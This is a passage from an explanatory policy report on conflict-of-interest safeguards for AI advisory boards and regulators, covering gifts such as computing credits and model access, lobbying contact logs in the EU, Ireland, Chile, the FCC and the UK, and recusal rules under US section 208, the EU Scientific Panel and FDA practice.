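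In July 2026, CREW (2026), an ethics watchdog, asked the FCC's inspector general to investigate. The Democracy Defenders Fund asked for Carr to be kept out of the Warner decision. The gift rules offer only a modest remedy because, as Shaub explained, an official who repays the value of an improper gift doesn't have to step aside from decisions about the giver. Stepping aside would also be awkward here, since the FCC had only three members and needs three for a vote.

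### Credits, model access, summits and speeches

Companies courting AI experts are more likely to offer things that researchers need for their work than gala tickets. Gifts that are useful for work are harder to recognise and refuse.

Under the US rules, free computing credits are valued at what a customer would pay, not what they cost the company. In the regulation's example, a pair of shoes that cost $17 to make and sells for $100 counts as a $100 gift. A few hours on a large computing cluster would therefore far exceed the $20 limit. But a special government employee could probably accept credits from a programme open to all academic researchers, because the government post would not be the reason for the offer. Credits that arrive a week after the appointment would be much harder to justify.

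Credits given to a member's university are closer to a grant than to a gift, and the EU panel's declaration form covers them as research support. The US gift rules would probably apply if the member had personally asked the company to send the credits there. Under those rules, an official who has to refuse a free computer is not allowed to suggest a charity to receive it instead.

When a company gives a body early access to an unreleased model that the body needs to test, no member has received a personal gift. The access becomes a personal gift if a member also uses the model for their own research. A monetary limit works poorly for this kind of gift. An unreleased model has no price, and the price of a subscription to a similar public model would understate the benefit, because a researcher who can study a model two months before everyone else may publish first. The company can also end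 the access at any time, which gives the member a reason to avoid annoying it. A better rule would have the body arrange all access itself and require members to declare any they get separately.

Whether someone may accept paid travel to an AI summit depends on who they are and who pays. A Commission official could not let a chip company or the Indian government pay for a flight to a summit in Delhi, but could accept one from the UN or an EU member state. A US official who speaks for their agency may accept free entry on the day of the speech, and the agency may accept the flight. A professor who serves part-time on a US government advisory committee may let a company fly them to a summit as an ordinary academic speaker, but not if the company invites them because of their committee seat. In practice, the company will often have both reasons, and neither of them may be able to say which mattered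 more.

Speaking fees are income, so the $20 limit doesn't apply to them. Separate US rules restrict outside pay for speeches about an official's government work, but are looser for special government employees. The EU panel's rules may be stricter in effect, because a speaking agreement with an AI provider is a contract and could make an expert ineligible.

### Ways around the rules

Companies can pay for officials to attend an event through its organiser. In one of the US regulation's examples, a defence contractor gives an industry association $4,000 to invite five Air Force officials, chosen by the contractor, to an $800 seminar. The officials may not accept the free places. In another, the contractor pays the same amount but the association chooses the guests, and an official may attend free with written permission. This distinction is sensible because the contractor gets less credit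 from a guest it did not choose. But a contractor could easily suggest names to the association over the phone, and the payment would look the same.

The rule on indirect gifts applies when the official suggests or approves the recipient. It doesn't clearly apply when a company funds a foundation that later decides on its own to invite a board member to a week-long retreat. Hospitality connected to an outside job is even less restricted, because the US exception for outside work lets a part-time adviser accept it from a client as long as nobody mentions the committee.

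Valuation rules can also greatly understate what a gift is worth. A guest at a free reception counts the food, drink and entertainment but not the rent of the venue, and may rely on the host's estimate of the cost per person unless it is clearly implausible. A dinner in a private museum could therefore be valued at little more than the cost of the meal.

Reporting thresholds leave out many smaller gifts. The US threshold follows the limit for gifts from foreign governments. The General Services Administration's *Revision to Foreign Gifts and Decorations Minimal Value* (2026) raised that limit from $480 to $525 in January 2026. Officials can also ignore smaller gifts when they add up what they received from one source. The Office of Government Ethics' *OGE Form 278e* (2024) set the cut-off for these at $192. At that cut-off, an official who lawfully accepted ten $190 tickets from one source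 would not have had to report any of the $1,900.

Agencies often keep disclosure paperwork in separate places. Martin (2026), in *Practical steps agencies can take to mitigate financial disclosure controversies*, warned that when different offices handle the forms for travel and widely attended gatherings, they create blind spots that dishonest officials can exploit. An ethics officer who sees only a member's list of shares won't notice that one of those companies also paid for two flights and a conference. Similarly, in Hololei's case, the travel forms recorded trips that were missing from his public list of meetings. Chile avoids some of this problem by publishing officials' meetings, trips and gifts in a single register.

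## Public logs of lobbying contacts

A contact log is the public record of an official's outside contacts. It shows, for example, whether a board member who refuses every gift still spends whole afternoons listening to one company's lobbyists. The log doesn't restrict meetings, and it applies whether or not the official has a financial interest in the matter.

A register of lobbyists, unlike a log of meetings, lists the organisations that try to influence a government, often with their clients and budgets. The EU's register shows that Meta spends about €10 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, but not which officials it has met. Those meetings appear in the European Commission's log, which does not list spending. Registers are a main tool in countries that regulate lobbying, and Jordán Palet (2017), in *Análisis de la ley Nº 20.730*, called Chile's choice of a log of meetings novel. Some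 systems combine the two. Ireland, for example, requires registered lobbyists to report their contacts.

### How four systems work

Whoever designs a log has to decide who writes the entries, which officials it covers, which kinds of contact count, how much detail an entry needs and how soon it appears. Officials are easier to supervise than lobbyists because there are fewer of them, but an official can decide that an awkward meeting wasn't lobbying. Lobbyists know exactly what they asked for and know about contacts by text message, but if they write the entries, a regulator has to chase thousands of organisations, including some it doesn't know about.

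It matters which officials must log their contacts, because aides often have far more meetings with lobbyists than their bosses. Transparency International EU's *Who has been lobbying the European Commission?* counted 3,474 meetings for EU commissioners and 10,437 for the staff of their private offices.

Until 2025, only European Commissioners, their private offices and directors-general had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) extended the duty to all managers from head of unit upwards. The Good Lobby's *The European Commission increases transparency* reports that this raised the number of officials covered from roughly 400 to 1,500. Within two weeks of a meeting, the manager must publish its date, place and subject, the name of the organisation met, and minutes with the main points, the positions expressed and any conclusions. A parallel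 decision covers commissioners and their private offices.

Managers may meet an organisation covered by the rules of the EU's transparency register only if it has registered. However, Daniel Freund (2026), a member of the European Parliament, notes that no law makes registration compulsory and that the register has no effective sanctions. The logging duty excludes spontaneous or purely social meetings, meetings with people who act only for themselves, and meetings where an organisation answers a specific request from the Commission for facts or expertise.

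Ireland requires lobbyists to record their contacts with officials. The Law Reform Commission's *Regulation of Lobbying Act 2015* (2015), a consolidated text of the Irish law, covers communications with ministers, legislators, special advisers and senior public servants, "whether oral or written and however made". The law requires reports from employers with more than ten full-time staff, trade bodies and campaign groups with at least one, and consultants who lobby for any of them. Each return lists the officials contacted, the subject, the result the lobbyist wanted and any former officials who took part. Lobbyists file within 21 days of the end of each four-month period, so a phone call on 1 January may not become public until 21 May.

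Two limits of the Irish law would matter for AI. An AI start-up with ten employees can usually lobby for itself without reporting, even if investors value it at a billion dollars. The law also exempts communications that concern only technical matters or the implementation of a policy, and much AI lobbying is about exactly how a company should test a model.

Chile's Law 20.730 of 2014 requires officials to record their lobbying contacts. According to the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Regula el lobby y las gestiones que representen intereses particulares* (2014), each entry must state who attended, whom they represented, whether anyone paid them to lobby, and the specific subject. Agencies update the log at least once a month, and it also covers official trips and gifts. An official who hears one side must give equal treatment to others who ask about the same matter, so the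 public log can also help a rival get a meeting. The provision most useful for AI boards requires members of three named expert panels to log contacts connected with their panel work, which extends the duty beyond permanent officials.

The US communications regulator, the FCC, has a stricter rule with a narrower scope. eCFR's *Permit-but-disclose proceedings* requires anyone who privately presents arguments to the FCC's decision-making staff about certain pending matters to put a memorandum on the public file, normally within two business days. The memorandum must list everyone who took part and summarise the data and arguments, generally in more than a sentence or two and not just as a list of subjects. The deadline is the same day in the last days before a vote, when the FCC allows few private contacts. FCC's *When are Ex Parte Presentations Allowed?* explains that the regulator generally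 bans private contacts in "restricted" proceedings, such as some contested licence cases.

| | European Commission | Ireland | Chile | FCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who records | The official | The lobbyist | The official | The outside party |
| Which contacts | Arranged meetings | Any oral or written communication | Meetings in person or by video | Any oral or written presentation |
| Detail | Organisation, subject, main points and conclusions | Officials, subject and intended result | People present, client, pay and specific subject | People present, and a summary of the arguments and data |
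| Deadline | Two weeks | 21 days after each four-month period | Monthly | Usually two business days |

The FCC's rule seems the most useful of the four, because a company's opponents can read its arguments and answer them before the decision. The rule depends on a particular decision with a public file. An AI board that gives general advice may have neither, but it could open a public file when it starts work on a specific report and apply the same rule until the report is finished.

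### Which AI bodies have to log contacts

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so the 2024 decision should cover its managers. It doesn't cover the specialists who evaluate models or the policy officers who draft guidance, unless they run a unit. If a company meets the office to answer a specific request for information about an incident, the exemption for requested facts should apply. That exemption is reasonable during an investigation, but it could keep a meeting out of the public log even if the company answers two questions and then spends an hour arguing against a new rule.

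The decision does not cover the experts on the EU's Scientific Panel, because they hold no management post in the Commission. Any such duty on them would have to come from the panel's own rules. Experts must declare their interests under those rules, but an expert could take five calls from a company's policy team without having any financial interest to declare. A company trying to influence an opinion on its model might find it easier to approach the expert leading the work than a head of unit whose meetings are published online.

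Members of the UN panel must disclose conflicts of interest, but these disclosures are not a log of lobbying contacts. The panel's co-chairs could add a log to the procedures they are writing. For the US president's science council, PCAST, open-records rules should let the public see a company's written submission, but a phone call to a member may leave no document to request. US lobbyists file quarterly reports that name the agencies they contacted but not the individual officials. Even a complete log would miss much of the influence on PCAST, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a member and already knows his company's view.

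Ireland's lobbying law exempts conversations inside an advisory group that mixes senior officials and outsiders, provided the group follows a Transparency Code. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum* (2025) records a meeting that October where people from Google, IBM, Microsoft and Meta met the junior minister for AI. If the forum follows the code, those companies' arguments won't appear in the lobbying register, and the public has to look for them in the forum's papers. Ireland's AI Advisory Council also publishes minutes, and its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Advisory Council* lists them back to at least February 2024. Minutes do not show who contacted members outside meetings.

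### What the logs have shown about AI policy

Most counts of AI lobbying in Brussels come from campaign groups. In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an analysis of the EU's transparency data. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reported that large technology companies had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament in the first half of 2025. That is about three every working day in total. AI was the most common topic, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025), and Amazon met Commission officials most often.

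The same groups calculated that the technology industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, which Euronews described as a rise of more than 50% in four years. This figure depends on what companies declare in the register. In a newer study, the groups put technology lobbying at €73 million in 2026, but they included only organisations that spend more than €1 million a year, so the two totals aren't comparable.

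Transparency International EU's April 2025 analysis, *New data, more corporate access?*, included the newly published meetings of Commission managers. It found 492 meetings on digital issues such as the AI Act and 21 that specifically mentioned the Green Deal, the EU's climate programme. Only three of the 20 organisations with the most meetings were NGOs. The counts by topic rely on what officials typed in the subject line, so a meeting about carbon rules listed under "competitiveness" would not have counted as a Green Deal meeting.

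Logs can also show when a company changes whom it lobbies. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told The Parliament Magazine, for its article *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels*, that Meta had increased its meetings with far-right members of the European Parliament. In December 2025 and January 2026, Meta met the Patriots for Europe group more often than any other group.

Britain publishes quarterly records of ministers' meetings, and journalists have used them to study Peter Kyle, who was technology secretary until September 2025. Stacey and Milmo (2025), in *Minister accused over surge in meetings with US big tech firms*, counted 28 meetings in six months with people close to or representing the technology sector, a rate nearly 70% higher than that of his predecessor, Michelle Donelan. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) counted 15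 meetings between January and March 2025 with Google, Anthropic, Amazon, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, or people representing them. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* counted 90 meetings between all ministers and five large companies in the second half of 2024.

A high count does not necessarily mean a close relationship. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's log for that quarter (DSIT 2025), Kyle met Anthropic and Microsoft on 6 January and Google the next day, each time to discuss the objectives of the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. At least three of the 15 meetings Tech.eu reported were therefore part of one round of talks about one policy. A minister preparing such a plan would be negligent not to speak to AI companies. Comparing those meetings with the number he held with critics of the plan, or with people whose jobs it might affect, would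 be more informative.

### Learning about contacts and changing them

These counts show that logs inform journalists and campaigners, but not that any official turned down a meeting or decided differently because of a log. The most direct claim about policy comes from an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2026) summarizes. The two groups compared the Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws including the AI Act, with the lobbying positions of large technology companies. They found a lot of overlap and concluded that the companies had shaped the proposals. But the Commission might have wanted looser rules anyway, for instance because member states did, which would produce the same overlap.

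The effect of logging on meetings is hard to measure because the log is usually the only record of them. Nobody published the meetings of most Commission managers before 2025, so a researcher can't easily check whether they met fewer companies afterwards. A better study might compare decisions, such as contract awards or changes to draft rules, in departments that started logging at different times.

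Massachusetts doctors prescribed differently under disclosure rules, which gives some reason to expect public logs to affect officials' behavior. But a doctor may be embarrassed to take a company's money, whereas meeting companies is part of an AI official's job. A log is therefore more likely to make an official add a meeting with a consumer group than cancel one with Google.

Enforcement at least gets people to file. The Standards in Public Office Commission's *Regulation of Lobbying in 2025* reports that Ireland had a record 2,872 registered lobbyists at the end of the year, and that they had filed more than 14,337 returns for 2025. Staff checked every return, asked for more information 795 times and received it each time. They also issued 469 fixed penalties of €200 for late filing. After they threatened to prosecute 113 lobbyists for not filing, all those who owed a return filed it.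 In Chile, a ministry training presentation, Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia (2025), describes monthly internal checks on whether officials have published their meetings on time.

Logs also help people find other records by showing them which meetings to ask about. Olivier Hoedeman, a campaigner, requested all documents related to a list of logged meetings between a commissioner's private office and technology companies, including one with IBM about AI and data protection. Someone in Britain did the same with Kyle's meetings with Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and DSIT's *Response* (2025) shows that the department released part of the information two months later.

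### How contacts stay out of the logs

A company can send someone else to meet officials on its behalf. The best-documented case comes from Chile, where six ministers attended private meetings that Pablo Zalaquett, a registered lobbyist, had arranged in 2022 and 2023. They discussed subjects including drought, pension reform and salmon farming, and did not log the meetings at the time. The comptroller-general's office (Contraloría General de la República) found in *Atiende los oficios N°s. 59.718 y 59.736* (2024) that the meetings had several features of lobbying, but it found no evidence that anyone had sought a specific decision of the kind the law lists. Under the office's earlier rulings, the ministers had therefore not broken the law.

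The comptroller tightened those rulings on the same day. In *Imparte instrucciones sobre aspectos de la Ley Nº 20.730* (2024), the Contraloría General de la República told officials to log every meeting with a registered lobbyist unless a legal exception applies, and to log a meeting when in doubt. Lobbying in a private home or outside working hours counts too. These are good rules for any AI board, because a member at a dinner with investors shouldn't have to decide whether a conversation about "the future of AI" was an attempt to influence a report.

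Lobbying through think tanks can be harder to spot. Chile's law exempts technical meetings to which officials invite experts from universities, foundations and think tanks, regardless of who funds those institutions. The Commission's exemption for requested expertise could have a similar effect. Trade associations appear in the Commission's log only under their own names, so a reader has to look up which AI companies belong to them. Ireland requires consultants to name their clients. Since 2024 its law has also covered some trade and campaign bodies with no employees, which prevents undisclosed lobbying through shell organisations.

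Former officials are also useful go-betweens. In July 2022 the *Guardian* reported that leaked files suggested Neelie Kroes, a former EU digital commissioner, had secretly helped Uber lobby the Dutch prime minister. Irish lobbyists must name any former senior official who took part in their lobbying. The European Commission's log names organisations but not the people they sent, so readers can't tell whether a former official was involved. When someone asked who had represented the Tony Blair Institute at a meeting with a commissioner's staff, the Commission withheld the names. The European Ombudsman suggested that it could ask such people for their consent to be named, but the Commission replied that this would be incompatible with its rules. If someone left the AI Office to work for an AI company and came back to lobby old colleagues, the log would show only the company's name.

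Companies can also meet staff whom the rules don't cover. The Guardian's *Starmer adviser held 16 undisclosed meetings with top US tech bosses* revealed that Varun Chandra, a business aide to the British prime minister, had confidential meetings with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta between October 2024 and October 2025. They discussed AI and regulation, and in one meeting he offered to help an executive meet the prime minister. These meetings may have been missing because nobody had to publish them. The page for DSIT's special advisers, for example, covers their gifts, hospitality and meetings with senior media figures, but not their meetings with technology companies. In Chile, the comptroller's office had read the list of covered officials narrowly for years, but its 2024 instructions added the heads of divisions, departments, offices and units.

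Systems that count only meetings miss calls and messages. Chile's regulations define a meeting as one held in person or by video, so an ordinary phone call seems to fall outside the definition. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Consejo para la Transparencia presenta propuestas para modernizar la regulación del lobby* (2024) reported that the country's transparency council wanted the log to include calls, emails, WhatsApp messages and meeting requests that officials refused. The government had proposed a bill for a new lobbying law that May (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, 2024). The European Commission defines a meeting as an "encounter" that someone has organised, which might include a scheduled call but probably not a text message. In 2022 the Commission said that it could not find texts between its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the head of Pfizer about a vaccine deal. In May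 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had not plausibly explained why it could not find them.

Even when a meeting is logged, the entry may contain very little information. DSIT (2025) lists the purpose of two meetings between a senior official and Birmingham University as "Catch up". DSIT (2026) records that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, met CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, "To discuss AI infrastructure". That could mean anything from a courtesy visit to a request for cheaper electricity. The Commission's minutes should be more informative, at least if managers write down what the company asked for.

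Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* noted that members of the European Parliament log the organisation under several versions of its name, which makes it hard to match meetings with the lobbying register. A drop-down list of registered organisations would mostly solve this.

Some officials leave meetings out of the log on the grounds that they were ordinary work. When the Chilean news site CIPER asked the Ministerio de Economía who had represented certain companies at meetings in the minister's diary, the ministry replied that it did not have those details because the lobbying law did not require it to log the meetings. In a case described by the Poder Judicial, Chile's judiciary, municipal officials recorded two trips only after the comptroller had raised the omission. They argued that they had interpreted the law differently in good faith. That may be true, but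 officials who had hoped to keep the trips hidden could give the same explanation.

Slow publication can make a log much less useful even when everyone follows the rules. UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services* (2025) drew on British records that came out in late March 2025 and covered the last three months of 2024. One official's dinner and "strategic dialogue" with Google in October, on a trip that cost taxpayers more than £6,000, became public about five months later. The government had published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January, before the records came out.

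### Whether logging makes advice less candid

The main objection to contact logs is that people speak less frankly when they know the public will find out. An AI company might privately warn a regulator that one of its safety tests went badly, but not if minutes of the conversation will be online in two weeks. Officials might also avoid an unpopular company even when they need to understand its technology.

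Most systems already have exemptions for some of these conversations. An employee who approaches a Commission manager purely as an individual, perhaps to report a danger at work, doesn't have to appear in the log. Ireland exempts communications if disclosing them could threaten someone's safety or the security of the state. Chilean officials can report meetings to the comptroller in confidence if they affect national security. The FCC lets companies ask to keep confidential information out of the public version of a filing.

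Irish lobbyists can also ask the regulator to delay publication, for up to six months at a time, if it could cause them a material financial loss or seriously harm their competitive position. None of the 2,872 registered lobbyists did so in 2025, which suggests that returns do not often expose commercial secrets. This doesn't prove that logging has no effect on candour, because a nervous lobbyist could write a bland return or avoid the conversation.

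The objection is much stronger against publishing minutes than against publishing names and dates. An AI panel could list every contact about a current report within a few days, naming the people involved and the specific subject, and withhold sensitive details until the report is out. The rule would also have to cover support staff, because otherwise a member could keep a conversation with a company private by asking an assistant to take the call.

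## Recusal

Recusal means that a board member withdraws from one piece of work because of a conflict of interest and carries on with the rest. It keeps the member out of the decision, whereas a contact log can show that the member met Nvidia four times before a decision on chip exports but can't stop the member from helping to make it.

### Degrees of withdrawal

Boards use "recusal" to mean very different things. In its weakest form, a member joins the discussion but doesn't vote. This does little to reduce the member's influence on a board that settles most points through discussion. Cain found that a suggested figure sways people even after they are warned about whoever supplied it, so a member who proposes an estimate and then abstains may already have had most of the influence a vote would give them.

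If a recused member leaves the room, colleagues can speak more freely, since it is awkward to call a company reckless in front of someone who works there. But a member who has read the meeting papers can still phone colleagues the night before to try to influence them. Withholding the papers makes that harder. On an AI board, it can also protect unpublished test results for a new model, which a shareholder could trade on and a competitor's employee could learn from.

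The strictest form of recusal also bars the member from helping to set the agenda. Otherwise, someone who owns shares in one AI company could suggest an inquiry into its main rival and then recuse themselves from it. In November 2026 the European Commission invited members of the EU's Scientific Panel to propose topics for future work. Conflicts are hard to spot at that stage, because a topic such as "cyber risk" doesn't name the companies it will affect.

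The guide for US health committees on the NIH website comes close to the strict version of recusal. It tells advisers not to work on a matter that may create a conflict, and to isolate themselves from the committee's work on it. This is easier if staff withhold the relevant papers from them and record in the minutes when they left.

### The US test, step by step

Section 208, the US criminal statute on conflicts of interest, requires recusal only when a member would participate personally and substantially in a particular matter that would have a direct and predictable effect on the member's own or imputed financial interests. A person who deliberately breaks the statute can go to prison for up to five years.

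Under the federal ethics regulations, people participate personally if they do the work themselves or actively supervise a subordinate who does it. Their participation is substantial if it is significant to the matter, even when someone else makes the final decision. Advice counts, so members of a purely advisory board are not exempt just because the president or an agency decides. Knowing about a matter or booking the meeting room is not substantial participation, but a single approval at a critical step can be.

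The second condition is the hardest to apply. A handout from the Office of Government Ethics, *The Nettlesome Question of Particular Matters of General Applicability* (2014), suggests asking how broad the matter's focus is, whether it focuses on a group that is identifiable for some independent reason, such as being an industry or a profession, and whether it affects that group differently from everyone else. Safety standards for trucks are a particular matter because they focus on the trucking industry, even though they are meant to protect everyone on the road. A safety rule for AI developers would be a particular matter for the same reason, but a change to health and safety rules for every employer in the country would not.

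Particular matters come in two types. Some, such as contracts, lawsuits, investigations and licence applications, involve specific parties. Others are of general applicability, which means they affect a whole class without naming anyone in it. In one of the handout's examples, a rule for a type of medical device is of general applicability even if only three or four manufacturers make the device, as long as others could enter the market. A rule for the most advanced AI models would therefore probably count as general, even though anyone in the field could list the companies it would affect.

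Some commenters on the government's draft exemption rules argued that section 208 covers only matters with specific parties. The Office of Government Ethics listed this argument among comments that were plainly unreasonable or clearly misunderstood the law (Federal Register, 1996).

An effect on the member's finances is direct if it has a close causal link to the decision. It is predictable if it is a real possibility rather than a speculative one. The amount does not matter, so an expected gain of $5 would be enough. Taken literally, this would disqualify anyone with a single share, so the Office of Government Ethics exempts small holdings.

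### A member with $20,000 of Nvidia shares

The exemptions, in title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, cover publicly traded shares. The limits apply to the combined holdings of the member, spouse and minor children. In a matter with specific parties, the family may own up to $15,000 of shares in those parties. It may own up to $25,000 of shares in other companies that the matter affects, but any shares in the parties count towards that total. In a matter of general applicability, the family may own up to $25,000 of shares in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them combined.

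The Office of Government Ethics raised the limit from $5,000 to $15,000 in *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002). The office's list of rules from February 2023 to March 2026 includes no further change.

Suppose a special government employee on an AI advisory committee owns $20,000 of Nvidia shares and has no other relevant interest.

| Work before the committee | Type of matter | Limit | Can the member take part? |
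|---|---|---|---|
| Report on national AI strategy | Too broad to be a particular matter | None | Yes |
| Export rule for all advanced chips | General applicability | $25,000 in one company, $50,000 in all | Yes |
| Nvidia's application for an export licence | Specific parties, and Nvidia is one | $15,000 | No, without a waiver or a sale of at least $5,000 of the shares |
| AMD's application for an export licence | Specific parties, and Nvidia is only affected | $25,000 | Yes |

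The last result seems too generous. If the government refuses AMD's licence, some of AMD's customers may turn to Nvidia, so the member has a clear reason to recommend refusal. In a very similar example in the regulation, an adviser to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) owns $20,000 of shares in the maker of the only similar lung cancer drug on the market. The adviser may still help review the new drug that would take sales from the existing one.

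Small changes to the member's finances can reverse the answers. If the member's husband owns another $8,000 of Nvidia shares, the family has $28,000, and the member can't work on the export rule. The same happens if the share price rises by more than a quarter while the committee is drafting. In the regulation's example, an employee is monitoring a company's contract when their shares in the company rise to $17,500, and the employee has to stop that work as soon as they know the value has passed $15,000. A member who owns $20,000 of Nvidia, $18,000 of AMD and $15,000 of Broadcom is under the limit for each company but $3,000 over the combined limit.

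Shares in private companies get no exemption under these rules. Someone with $24,000 of Nvidia shares can help write a rule for the whole chip industry, but someone with $500 of shares in a private AI start-up can't help write a rule that would predictably affect it. Marta, the computer scientist with a $400,000 stake in a start-up, would have to recuse herself, and so would a colleague who had accepted a few shares for an afternoon's advice.

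A member can also combine the exemption for small holdings with the one that lets advisers work on industry-wide matters affecting their employer. The regulation gives the example of an engineer who works for a defence contractor and owns $20,000 of its shares. The employment exemption doesn't cover the shares, but the exemption for small holdings might. By the same reasoning, an Nvidia engineer with $20,000 of Nvidia shares might be able to advise on an export rule for all advanced chips.

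An ethics official could still object that the exemption for the job doesn't apply, because such a rule would affect Nvidia more than other chipmakers. A neighbouring exemption in the regulation, for officials on leave from a university, gives this objection some support. Those officials may not help design a grant programme if their university is one of only two or three likely to win the money, even though any university can apply.

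### Advice too broad to trigger recusal

Most of what AI boards produce resembles the strategy report in the first row of the table. The Office of Government Ethics' handout gives several precedents for treating such work as too broad for section 208, including the Council of Economic Advisers' recommendations on growth and an advisory panel's deliberations on federal tax reform, even though every member of that panel presumably paid taxes. An AI strategy that covers schools, defence, jobs, research and energy would almost certainly be too broad as well.

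This makes sense for a criminal law, because if advice about the whole economy could be a crime, nobody with investments could safely give any. But a national strategy could easily change Nvidia's value by more than a single export licence would, and a member with $20 million of Nvidia shares is as free to work on the strategy as a member with $20,000.

The rule on appearances doesn't close this gap, because it applies only to matters with specific parties. It bars US advisers from such a matter if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless the agency authorises them to take part. In NIH's example, an adviser may not discuss the authorisation of a vaccine if their brother works for the company that makes it. If the brother worked for Nvidia, the adviser would have to stay out of Nvidia's licence application but could work on the export rule and the strategy.

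A broad project can become a particular matter as it gets more specific. The handout treats a proposal for general health care reform as a broad matter, but regulations implementing the bill's limits on drug prices as a particular one. It advises officials to watch for these transitions, but says they don't generally need to break a broad matter into components to see whether any of them is particular. A chapter on chip exports could therefore require no recusal as part of a 200-page strategy, even though it would have required recusal as a separate report.

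Officials can also avoid the test by dividing their work into parts. In 2019 David Bernhardt, a former lobbyist for a Californian water district, was running the Interior Department while it worked on sending more water to such districts. He had signed an ethics pledge for former lobbyists that uses the same definition of a particular matter. In its ethics memorandum, the department considered two of the project's documents separately and concluded that neither was a particular matter. Campaign Legal Center (2019), a watchdog group, objected that the memorandum did not address whether the overall effort to maximise water deliveries to an identifiable class of contractors was one. That seems the right question. An AI agency could similarly split a rule for model developers into a glossary, a testing manual and a reporting form, none of which looks like a particular matter on its own.

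A board can set a wider rule for itself. It could, for example, keep members with more than $50,000 in AI companies from drafting any chapter that deals with those companies' products, but let them comment on the draft in writing. Breaking such a rule wouldn't be a crime, so the board could define it less precisely.

### The EU panel's method

The EU manages conflicts of interest on its Scientific Panel mainly by choosing which members work on each task. Article 6 of the European Commission's implementing regulation makes the panel's secretariat responsible for identifying and managing potential conflicts. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre run the secretariat together. Under Article 7, the Commission consults the panel's chair and then picks members for each task based on their expertise and availability, while also considering factors such as possible conflicts and security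 concerns. It may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the task, and two contributors.

This avoids most of the hard questions in the American test, such as whether a matter is "particular" or whether $20,000 is too much. The Commission can pass over an expert before any work begins, and with 60 members and three places to fill, it should usually be able to find someone suitable. The method also works for ties that section 208 does not cover. A member who left OpenAI two years ago and kept no shares has no financial interest in it, but the Commission could still give questions about OpenAI to someone else.

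The Commission needs such a method because, as LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) noted, the final regulation dropped a draft requirement that experts have no conflict of interest.

The disadvantage is that the Commission has wide discretion and outsiders see little of how it uses it. A conflict is one factor among several, so the Commission could appoint the best-qualified expert despite a large shareholding. If the Commission asks a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf, Article 7(4) requires it to check whether this could affect the member's impartiality in a task they are already doing for the panel. If so, the member must give up that task. Oddly, the regulation has no equivalent rule for members who hold shares, which is a more serious problem.

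Assignment also does less to control votes and work that members start themselves. Any member can decide to prepare a formal alert about a risky model, and the whole panel votes on it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert can lead the Commission to classify a model as a systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties on safety testing, incident reporting and security. Articles 6 and 7 have no rule on whether a member with shares in that developer may vote.

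Article 8 leaves voting, and how the independence rules apply in practice, to the panel's rules of procedure. The panel adopts these rules of procedure by simple majority, in agreement with the secretariat, which must publish them. They need to specify who decides that a member must step aside, whether that member still receives the papers, and whether anyone records the reason.

They also need to account for how recusal affects the voting threshold. An alert requires a simple majority of the panel's members, which appears to mean 31 of all 60 rather than a majority of those voting. If 12 members with ties to a company stepped aside, an alert about its model would need 31 of the remaining 48 votes, or nearly two-thirds. Each recusal would have the same effect as a vote against the alert, so a company with ties to many members would benefit when they stepped aside. Counting the majority only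 among members eligible to vote would fix this, though the Commission might have to amend the regulation first.

### How often members step aside

The panel is too new to have a record of recusals, but the FDA's advisory committees have a long one. In March 2026 GAO, Congress's auditor, reported on the 17 meetings about opioids that two of these committees held between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA invited about 29 members to each, or 496 in all. On 15 occasions a member didn't take part because of a potential financial conflict, either by choice or because the agency excluded them. The FDA granted one waiver for a financial conflict and seven authorisations to members whose impartiality someone might reasonably have questioned.

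GAO compared these results with the FDA's other meetings on drugs up to September 2024.

| Committee | Meetings | Invitations | Recusals | Recusals per 100 invitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioids (two committees) | 17 | 496 | 15 | 3.0 |
| Cancer drugs | 26 | 673 | 57 | 8.5 |
| Antimicrobial drugs | 17 | 416 | 15 | 3.6 |
| Hormone and metabolic drugs | 8 | 175 | 2 | 1.1 |
| All drug meetings not on opioids | 107 | 2,566 | 123 | 4.8 |

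Cancer specialists account for almost half of the recusals in the last row, probably because so many of them run trials for drug companies. AI boards would presumably resemble the cancer committee more than the hormone committee, since many leading AI researchers have worked with the companies that build the models.

A low rate could mean that few members have conflicts, that the FDA avoids inviting people who do, or that it misses some conflicts. GAO's figures don't show which explanation is right. They count people the FDA contacted about a meeting, so they leave out experts it never approached because it already knew about their ties.

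The public can look up the FDA's waivers but not its authorisations for members who might appear biased. FDA officials told GAO that federal rules on confidential disclosure generally prevent the agency from publishing these authorisations. According to a study cited by GAO, there were 201 authorisations across 385 FDA committee meetings between 2008 and 2014, or about one for every two meetings.

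The public can't look up how the FDA decides who has a financial conflict. In 2008 the FDA published guidance with a ten-step procedure. A 2012 law required guidance on how the FDA reviews interests that members disclose but that don't disqualify them under section 208. The FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance in 2019, intending to update it, but had not published a replacement when GAO reported, more than 13 years after the law. In July 2025, officials said a draft was under review. The health department agreed with GAO's recommendations to set a timetable and to post the current method online in the meantime.

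An expert deciding whether to accept an invitation can't work out the FDA's likely decision on recusal, and a critic can't check whether the agency treats two similar members alike, though neither problem shows that its decisions have been bad. An AI board could avoid both problems by publishing a page of worked examples before its first meeting.

### Whether conflicted members vote differently

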